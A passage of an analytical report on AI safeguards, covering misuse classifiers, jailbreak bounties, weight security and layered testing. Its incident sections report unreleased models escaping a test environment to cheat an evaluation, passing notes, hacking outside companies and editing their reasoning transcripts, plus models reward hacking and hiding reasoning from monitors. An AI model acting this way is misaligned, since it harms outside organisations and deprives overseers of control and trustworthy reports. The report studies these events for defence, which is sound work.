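The 1% figure is for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a small one. Costs in deployment can also differ from those reported in a paper. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that classifiers made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models.

### Why rare dangers cause many false alarms

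Dangerous requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly blocks harmless requests. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 100 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Each day it stops 95 dangerous requests and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. More than 99.9% of the requests it blocks are therefore harmless, even though it classifies about 99.9% of all requests correctly.

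Now the company adds a first stage that uses less compute than the classifier. This stage passes on to the classifier the same 95 dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones, about a million. The classifier has the same error rates as before, so it blocks 0.1% of that million, or about 1,000 harmless requests, and stops 95% of the 95 dangerous ones, or about 90. False alarms fall by 99%, and the classifier runs on only about one request in a hundred, but about ten dangerous requests a day get through instead of five.

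These figures assume that the two stages err independently, so that a harmless request that trips the first stage is no more likely than any other harmless request to trip the second. In practice this is rarely true, since a virologist's question about a dangerous pathogen may well trip both. In the worst case, all 100,000 harmless requests that the second stage would have blocked by itself are among the million it receives. The company then saves computing but blocks as many harmless requests as it would with the second stage alone. Overlap helps with dangerous requests, however. If both stages catch the same 95, the pair stops 95 instead of 90.

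Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier. But they compared the scores on jailbreak attempts, so their result doesn't show how often both would wrongly flag the same virologist. Their system also averages the two scores, while the invented service leaves the final decision to its second stage.

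The same arithmetic shows why universal jailbreaks matter. Suppose the man needs 30 answers, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier. He would need about 20 attempts per answer, or 600 in all, and the 570 blocked ones would make his account stand out. With a universal jailbreak, he might get nearly all his answers on the first attempt, with few blocked requests.

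### Reviewing conversations and closing accounts

Real-time classifiers have to decide while a user waits. A company that keeps logs can examine them later with slower, more powerful tools. Anthropic did this for Opus 4 to find jailbreaks in use and to estimate how often people were discovering new ones. Later review can also connect requests that look innocent on their own. But the company has to store what its users write, which reduces their privacy.

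Anthropic has since added a kind of review that takes less computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude, after each answer, to judge the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look, and gives its reason in one sentence. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words.

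On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these figures are based on another classifier's ratings, they don't count misuse that both missed. A jailbreak that gets the model to help might also get it to rate the conversation as harmless. Zhang and colleagues treat self-assessment as an additional layer, and report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found.

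A 1% false-positive rate would be intolerable for blocking. If each request at the hypothetical service were a separate conversation, that rate would produce a million false alarms a day. More false alarms are acceptable in later review because it doesn't interrupt anyone's work, but no staff could read a million conversations a day. The priority rating is therefore essential, because it determines which cases a person reads.

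A user who needs only one answer will already have it by the time anyone reviews the log. Zhang and colleagues describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which attackers, probably working for a state, used Claude to attempt break-ins at about 30 organisations. Anthropic disrupted the campaign, but the attempts had already taken place. Review is more useful against long projects, such as the months of guidance described in Anthropic's threat model for weapons.

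When reviewers find misuse, the company can close the account. Anthropic enforces its rules with automated systems and human review, and it can disable at least one tool for suspicious accounts without closing them. A ban harms an innocent customer far more than a blocked request does, so it requires stronger evidence. A guilty customer can return under another name or with a stolen key, which account-level controls then have to catch.

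### Repairing the safeguards after a jailbreak

Banning a user doesn't stop others from using the same jailbreak. The company can fix it only after someone discovers or reports it. For Opus 4, Anthropic offered outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, with larger rewards for those that worked on more questions and produced better answers. It calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find one would earn $520 an hour at the top rate. It also hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

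Once Anthropic has an example of an attack, it uses a language model to write many variations and trains a new classifier on them. Making the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one or two hours, but deploying it can take days. Anthropic expected to fix most problems within one to ten days. An attack that exposes a design flaw could take weeks or months to fix.

Repairs can also make a classifier more likely to block people doing legitimate work. In one experiment, a classifier wrongly blocked 17.9% of a set of harmless advanced biology questions before it was trained on new jailbreaks, and 21.5% afterward. That set is a much harder test than ordinary traffic, so these figures don't contradict the 0.05%. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless examples from advanced biology would probably reduce the problem.

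Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for Opus 4 would exist on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. At 20%, the model would be exposed for 73 days a year. That is tolerable if an attacker needs steady help for months and loses it whenever the company closes a gap, but much less reassuring if the attacker can collect a complete plan in a day and carry it out alone. Anthropic said it could not be confident about the latter possibility.

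Some jailbreaks do not warrant an emergency response. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which they used to get the model to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also wrongly flags routine coding and debugging more often.

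Anthropic then published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero, regardless of the other factors. So getting a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody knew about it, but would be harmless today because every scanner detects it.

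### One model with two sets of safeguards

Security professionals and criminals both break into systems, but only the professionals have the owners' permission. Their requests about software flaws may look identical, so a classifier that works only from text cannot always tell them apart.

Anthropic's response is differentiated access, in which different users get the same model with different safeguards. It had restricted an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. It kept this approach for the 5.1 versions.

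Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four categories. They are meant to block "prohibited" uses such as ransomware, which help attackers much more than defenders. They also block "high-risk dual use", which includes developing exploits and testing whether one can break into a system. Anthropic accepts that security professionals routinely do this second kind of work, but says it will block these requests until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. "Low-risk dual use", such as looking for flaws that other widely available models can already find, sometimes gets through. The classifiers are meant to allow the fourth category, ordinary debugging and defence.

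The vetting behind Mythos 5 establishes who is making a request and with what authority, which the text of the request does not show. The drawback is that a competent tester whom Anthropic has not vetted is treated the same as a criminal. A key stolen from a vetted organisation is also worth more, because it gives access to a more dangerous product.

Anthropic also made Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, leaving what it calls a "safety margin" larger than for any of its earlier models. With this margin, a minor jailbreak may get an attacker past the classifier only for requests that were harmless anyway. However, the margin also blocks legitimate users' requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer triggered the safeguards by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its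 release, although the same question soon got a normal answer.

To soften such mistakes, Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, which quotes the launch announcement, this applied to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another. A student with a harmless question gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. The arrangement is safe only if the older model refuses to give the dangerous help or is unable to.

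### The dispute over hidden downgrades

Anthropic disclosed in Fable 5's 319-page system card that it would make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, for example at building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. It planned not to tell users when their requests were affected. According to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable 5 would still handle these requests itself, but Anthropic would weaken the answers by changing the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

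Anthropic's reason, in an excerpt quoted by Willison (2026), was that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it did not want to help those most willing to violate the terms.

Researchers reacted angrily. According to Understanding AI, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and said that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, found it "shockingly hostile". Critics feared that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities properly or use it for research in the public interest. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow AI's improvement of itself, the company with the best model should stop using it for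 frontier research and let everybody else have it.

Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the release, promising that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the model through its programming interface would receive a reason for each refusal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson: "We made the wrong tradeoff." (His article describes the original plan as a silent switch to a less capable model, which does not match the system card.) Anthropic kept the restriction itself and now also justified it on national security grounds, saying that it did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up in AI chips and software.

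Hiding a safeguard has a security benefit, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try something else. But the secrecy could harm users Anthropic flagged by mistake. At the hypothetical service, 0.03% of traffic would be 30,000 requests a day. Users who see a block can rephrase the request, complain or use another model, but those who unknowingly get a weakened answer may publish a misleading test result or rely on bad code. Other users have to wonder whether it has happened to them. The restriction also protected Anthropic from competitors, which made it harder to present the secrecy as a safety measure.

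### What remains when the weights are public

Nearly every safeguard described so far depends on the model running on computers that the developer controls. If the developer publishes the weights, the man in the example can download them and run the model on his own machines. The developer then has no account to close and no logs of his requests. It can publish a classifier alongside the model, but the man can choose not to run it.

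A model's trained refusals are included in its weights, but such refusals failed to stop most of the jailbreaks in Sharma and colleagues' test. Someone who downloads the weights can try as many jailbreaks as he likes without anyone noticing. He can also train the refusals away, since no company is filtering his training data.

The safeguard most weakened by publishing a model's weights is the ability to fix gaps after release. A developer that hosts its model can often close a gap for every user within days. If the weights are public, the developer can release a better-protected version, but anyone who wants to misuse the model will keep using the old one. The developer therefore has to decide before publication whether the model would be acceptable with its refusals removed and without the safeguards that ran on the developer's servers.

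## Securing the model inside the company

If someone steals the weights of an unreleased model, the developer has as little control over them as if it had published them. RAND (2024) counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND cites an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running a model. At that rate, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for what GPT-4 cost to train. States have a further motive, because stealing the newest weights could let them catch up without the wait. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, as Mathur reported.

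A model can also do harm without its weights leaving the company, because companies test and use their models internally long before releasing them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. No customer was involved, so holding back the release would not have prevented the attack. Gioino (2026) writes in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the models had escaped a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. They had passed notes to one another for months beforehand and were later found to have breached a second company. According to KTVU, Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

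OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test. Its monitoring, which might have made up for that, failed to flag what the agents were doing.

Companies have good reason to switch safeguards off when testing the most a model can do, because they would learn little from a model that refuses to try. But the test environment is then nearly the only thing containing the model, just when testers are pushing it to use its most dangerous abilities. Such a test therefore needs stricter isolation than ordinary use, and someone watching who can stop it.

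Anthropic's Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions when they hacked three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in one case an outside party's test environment was misconfigured, which allowed internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. A developer that shares its model with outside testers has to check their containment as well as its own.

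These cases are strong evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but weaker evidence about everyday use by staff, because the companies had removed protections on purpose.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND has worked out in detail what adequate protection against theft would involve. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They also defined five security levels, based on which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the controls of those below it.

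| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it demands | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate attempts | Weights only on servers, control of all copies, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them | 2 |
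| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | 8 |

The number of layers doubles because stronger attackers are more likely to break each one. Suppose a criminal group has a 30% chance of getting through any single layer. It would get through two independent layers 9% of the time and four less than 1% of the time. A state with a 70% chance per layer would get through two layers 49% of the time, four 24% of the time and eight about 6% of the time. The calculation holds only if the layers are independent and the attacker has to pass them all. An attacker who found a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server would bypass all eight.

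RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system secured only to SL2. In 2025, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must protect against, which left that standard short of RAND's SL3 for insiders.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It also thought that standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A model that customers use has to be connected to the internet somehow, but a company can run an unreleased model on an isolated network. Holding a model back can therefore make its weights safer if the company isolates it.

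Capping the data that leaves a company's servers could slow the theft of a model's weights, especially when the model has few users. Frontier models' weights take up terabytes, while the text the models produce takes up very little space. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, and its service sends a million users about 1,000 words each per day, or six gigabytes in total. If hardware capped outgoing data at that rate, a thief who captured the entire allowance would need 333 days to get the weights out. With 100 million users, the cap would have to be a hundred times higher, and the theft would take just over three days. A model that only a few hundred staff use could have a far tighter cap.

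RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they would prevent theft with little disruption to legitimate use, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others considered such a reduction unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed most about SL4 and SL5, with opinions ranging from the view that SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Companies can therefore treat the advice for the lower levels as fairly settled and the advice for SL4 and SL5 as informed guesses.

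### What companies report about their security

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommended two-party control, under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Employees who need access must ask a colleague, give a reason and accept a time limit. Anthropic said it was already introducing this control. It is a form of multi-person approval, which RAND later placed at security level 3 (SL3).

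By November 2026, Anthropic had set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive frontier models. Mathur reports that the company plans to move more research into similar environments, so that thieves can't take its algorithms either. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had already cut off most outbound internet traffic from its clusters by default. These steps resemble the isolation that RAND asks for at SL4.

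Anthropic is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude helps to write. RAND sets its strictest limits on suppliers at SL5. At SL1, it advises organisations against building their own security products, because inexperienced ones are more likely to add flaws than remove them. Anthropic has far more expertise than such organisations, but it still has to check Claude's code with particular care if the software will help to contain later versions of Claude.

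The company moved about 150 product engineers to security starting in April, and Axios reports that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its old job. Nolan adds that dozens of technical staff have since moved indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following.

Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this was representative of what AI-driven searches for flaws were finding across the industry. The number shows that Anthropic searched hard, but it doesn't measure how serious the issues were or how many remain.

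A company can estimate how many security flaws it has not yet found by having two teams search the same system independently. Suppose one team finds 1,000 flaws and the other finds 800, including 600 that the first team also found. The second team found 60% of the first team's flaws. If it also found about 60% of all flaws, there are about 1,333 in total. The teams found 1,200 different flaws between them, so about 133 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, since flaws that are hard for one team to spot are likely to be hard for the other too. Outsiders would learn more from an estimate like this than from a count of repairs.

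Mathur's and Scripps News's accounts of the clusters support the conclusion that Anthropic has made the weights harder to steal, but they don't establish whether the clusters would stop a criminal syndicate, a state's routine operations or a state's best team. They also don't give a RAND security level, the number of people who can access the weights, or the number of independent layers of security around them.

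### Deciding how staff may use a new model

A company that has secured a model's weights still needs rules for what its own staff may do with the model. OpenAI holds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use. In a review like this, the company has to decide who may use the model, for what work, under what monitoring, and when to give more people access.

Permission to use a model should be separate from permission to access its weights. RAND points out that most uses don't require reading the full weights, so a company can let many employees query a model while giving very few access to the files. It still makes sense to start with a small group of users, because an attacker could take over any additional account and unusual activity is easier to notice in a small group.

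The risk of using a model inside the company depends as much on its tasks as on the number of users. A model that only answers questions can do less damage than an agent that runs code and has access to passwords and the internet. A company can allow the first use while it is still testing whether the second is safe. Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for coding and agentic work, which is riskier and therefore needs stronger monitoring.

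After the summer's incidents, both companies introduced new monitoring. According to Fortune, OpenAI's tools are designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's system scans a model's actions as it works. If an action looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, the system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person.

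Blocking first is safer when an agent works quickly, since an agent that takes one action per second could take 1,800 in half an hour. But false alarms then interrupt legitimate work. That may be tolerable in a hacking test, but it is a bigger problem if thousands of employees rely on the model. Both systems also depend on detection, which failed in the Hugging Face incident, and a shorter deadline for responding to alerts doesn't help if there is no alert.

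Monitoring also has to work when the model tries to tamper with it. Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to cover their tracks and modify the transcripts of their reasoning. His colleague Alan Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", Gioino reports. A company should therefore keep its logs where the model can't change them. RAND recommends protecting monitoring logs in hardware at SL4 to defend against human attackers, and the same measure would help against a model.

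The last decision is when to widen access. Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model in 2026, "limiting its use while we continued testing and strengthened our monitoring and controls" (quoted by Johnson). The word "full" suggests that some employees were already using it. Amodei counted this among the company's "costly delays", which is plausible, since staff had to do without their best tool for at least some of their work.

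Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* lists the internal delay separately from the pretraining delay and the paused general release. Neither Reuters nor Johnson gives the model's name, the length of the delay, the number of staff who kept access, or the results that would justify wider use. Outsiders can conclude that Anthropic was willing to restrict itself, but they can't judge whether the restriction was tight enough, or whether the company lifted it because the controls had improved or because staff wanted the model. Conditions for lifting the restriction, written down before the delay began, would make that easier to check, as would the exit criteria for the reassigned teams.

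### Two weeks before a model helps build its successor

Anthropic has a separate rule for AI research, which its models already speed up. This would become full recursive self-improvement if models built their successors without human intervention. Amodei says AI systems can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that allowing it without human oversight would be dangerous.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Employees may still use it for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei said Anthropic could lengthen the wait over time.

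How much this slows development depends on how often the company finishes new models. If it finishes a frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of capabilities research for about 12% of each cycle, compared with 50 to 75% under the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for legislation. Research would slow by less than that, because staff can keep using the previous model. The trial would therefore slow development only slightly, but it would give the company some time to examine a model before relying on it.

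The waiting rule also leaves room for interpretation, because someone has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. The second decision is difficult because a better way of training a model to follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. The rule as reported also doesn't cover unfinished versions that staff might use before training ends, which is when the wait starts. Publishing the start and end dates of each model's wait, along with what the tests found in between, would show whether the wait ever changes a decision.

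### Keeping a model internal for good

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

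The sources gave two technical reasons. The first is that more capable models get better at cheating to collect rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting round safety restrictions. The second is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their step-by-step reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Researchers have relied on reading that reasoning to catch cheating, so if the sources are right, one of the main ways of checking a model before wider use is becoming less reliable as the need for it grows.

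More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but it doesn't show what share of the two companies' staff agree. Worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter, and Mills gives no test results that others could check. Still, the disclosed break-ins support the claim that the companies have had trouble containing their models. Neither company's reply, as Mills reports it, disputes the account. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead. Six days later Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing this. The disagreement with the most worried employees is therefore about whether researchers can solve the control problem in time.

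Staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent most misuse, because criminals could not open an account to use them. The public could still get some benefits. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Some insiders suggest offering limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. But Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers warn that even internal testing and use carry risks.

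Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since the models that did the damage were internal.

At a briefing in September, Chan said that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents but did not name one. The companies have admitted that safeguards were missing during tests, but not that they were missing from all internal use. Chan also argued that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the settings in which they have been using the model.

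Keeping a model for internal use only could weaken its security. A planned release gives a company a deadline for testing its safeguards and a reason to publish the results. Without a planned release, the company may delay both the testing and the publication while its staff use the model every day. The model would also be a more valuable target for theft, since nobody outside the company could buy anything comparable. However, the company could isolate the weights far more strictly than those of a public model. It would lose much of that advantage if it connected the model to its code, its research systems and the internet to make it more useful to staff.

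## Testing whether the safeguards are enough

Before releasing a model or letting more staff use it, a company needs to know how often an attack would get past all its safeguards. It can't work this out by testing each safeguard separately, because the answer also depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same attacks.

### What several layers are worth together

Suppose a company has three layers of safeguards that miss 10%, 20% and 5% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks would get through all three (0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001), even though each layer is mediocre on its own.

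Suppose 2% of attacks defeat all three layers for a shared reason, and the layers perform as before on the other 98%. The share that gets through is 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001), or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the earlier 0.1%. Improving one layer now makes almost no difference. If the company halves the third layer's miss rate, the total falls only from 2.10% to 2.05%. If it instead reduces the share of attacks that defeat all three layers for a shared reason from 2% to 1%, the total falls to 1.1%.

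Layers of safeguards can easily share a weakness when one company builds them all on the same assumptions. If the company's threat model leaves out a type of weapon, the people who train the AI to refuse harmful requests, write the classifiers' rules and review conversations may all overlook requests about it.

Testers can look for shared weaknesses by running the same attacks against each layer alone and then against all of them together. Out of 10,000 attacks, the three layers with the shared weakness would miss 1,180, 2,160 and 690 when tested alone. If they failed independently, about 18 attacks would get through all three, but because of the shared weakness, about 210 would. An outside tester can make this comparison only if the developer agrees to switch layers off. OpenAI switched layers off for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) when the institute looked for universal jailbreaks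 of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, conclude that every current safeguard has flaws but that layering them can offer much stronger protection. They also cite research showing that sophisticated attackers can defeat several layers by designing attacks to break each one. Because these attackers choose their attacks deliberately, an average miss rate understates the danger they pose. The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reports slow progress on worst-case robustness, which is how well a model withstands the most effective attacks.

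### Persistence

The risk also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, an attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in 1,000.

Closing accounts therefore counts as a layer, even though it doesn't make any single attempt less likely to succeed. If the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker needs about 100 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. Bans do much less against 1,000 people who each try once. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is still 63%, none of their accounts looks unusual, and whoever succeeds can share the jailbreak with the rest.

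Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have a 6.7% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds would be 99.9%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which improves their chances, while repeating a failed idea adds little.

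That finding comes from developers' own figures for prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to get round safeguards. It covers models released between April 2024 and July 2025, so it is a poor guide to the best-protected models of late 2026. Still, a company that publishes only the success rate for single attempts leaves out much of what a reader needs to know.

### Automated tests

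The easiest way to test safeguards is to run a fixed collection of attacks against them and count how many get through. A company can repeat this on every new version. OpenAI, for example, reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer work on new models.

Anthropic ran automated tests on the classifiers it planned to release with Claude Opus 4. It applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. It also tried attacks that outsiders had used successfully against an early version of its classifiers. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. But people had developed the attacks in this second test against a different system, so it didn't measure how well the new classifiers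 would block attacks from someone who was studying them.

A score also means little unless the reader knows what was in the test. The same classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of the questions in two public collections on dangerous biology and related subjects, but 100% of those from Anthropic's own trial of attack planning. Anthropic didn't expect to block everything in the public collections, because their makers had left out the most hazardous questions for safety reasons. A higher score on them could have meant that the classifiers were blocking more harmless science.

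Anthropic's test of its repair process was better designed. Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date, trained a classifier on variations of the older attacks, and tested it on the newer ones. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Because the test attacks came later than the training attacks, the test is closer to what happens after release, although both sets came from the same group of testers. Anthropic expects that some future attacks will evade such repairs entirely.

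Automated tests can also measure only one layer of safeguards. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in the model's trained refusals, which work alongside classifiers and later review. The figures therefore don't mean that 41% of such attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol as customers used it.

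The choice of attacks matters as much as their number. A November 2026 case study by AISI showed that this choice can make tests of monitoring systems misleading. Even without meaning to, a company can get a misleadingly reassuring score by testing against attacks it already knows how to stop.

### Human attackers and bounties

People can invent attacks that no existing collection contains. Anthropic's main test with human attackers was a public challenge in which participants tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to work on all eight. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight. Anthropic estimates that each of the four spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

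Even when a technique worked on most of the questions, participants had to do more work to answer the rest. Those who had already answered seven spent at least three more hours on the last. The challenge also graded each answer, so participants knew when they were right. Someone making a real weapon would have no such grader and might not notice a wrong answer.

In an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break a classifier-protected model. None found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would.

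This evidence is weaker because neither group attacked the system Anthropic released. The released classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge, and Anthropic had set them to block fewer harmless requests. The company acknowledged that either difference might make them easier to beat. Attackers also had little practice against classifiers at the time. A company that changes its safeguards after a successful test has to repeat at least part of the test.

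The 50-hour average measures how long it takes to find a jailbreak, which is useful for judging whether a lone attacker would succeed. It doesn't measure how long a jailbreak will stay secret. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker needs only the time it takes to find and copy it, so the average is reassuring only if the company also detects leaked jailbreaks and blocks them quickly.

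Paid bounties continue this kind of testing after release and attract people the company would not have thought to hire. But a month without reports is hard to interpret, because people may have found no jailbreaks, or those who found one may have been able to earn more by selling it elsewhere. For this reason, Anthropic said it would watch black-market prices and the number of active testers. By the time Opus 4 came out, Anthropic's bounty and other red-teaming had found several jailbreaks that could extract dangerous information, and the company said it had effective remedies for them.

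### Whether a successful jailbreak gives useful help

A jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still produce a poor answer. Anthropic scored answers in the public challenge by how many important details they contained. On seven of the eight questions, the successful jailbreaks scored lower on average than a model without safeguards. On one question, they averaged 6.0 points, compared with 9.6 for the unprotected model. But participants had little reason to improve an answer once it passed, and Anthropic thinks this probably explains much of the gap.

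Anthropic tested what people could do with a jailbreak. It recruited 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology and asked them to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model with a working jailbreak that an expert had developed. Each had up to 16 hours.

The group with the unprotected model produced significantly better plans than the other two. The jailbreak group showed no statistically significant advantage over the internet-only group, even though Anthropic had given it an extra day because of technical problems. The trial directly tested whether the safeguards reduced the help that novices got, but with eight people in each group, it could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others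 would damage the model's answers as much.

### Comparing companies on the same attacks

Companies choose their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies in July 2026. They work with FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security. The researchers tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model, all based largely on publicly known techniques. The attacks used dangerous requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

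| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure comes from FAR.AI's launch statement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit, since the search never succeeded on those two models. FAR.AI says the strongest and weakest models differ by more than a hundredfold. That holds for Grok, where the ratio is at least 245, but for Gemini the published figures support a ratio of only about 51.

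The results for Grok and Gemini are strong evidence of inadequate safeguards, because the attacks required few resources and other companies were already stopping them. A newer model was not always safer. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on the newer Grok 4.5, but they produced at least as many on Grok 4.5 in the other four fields.

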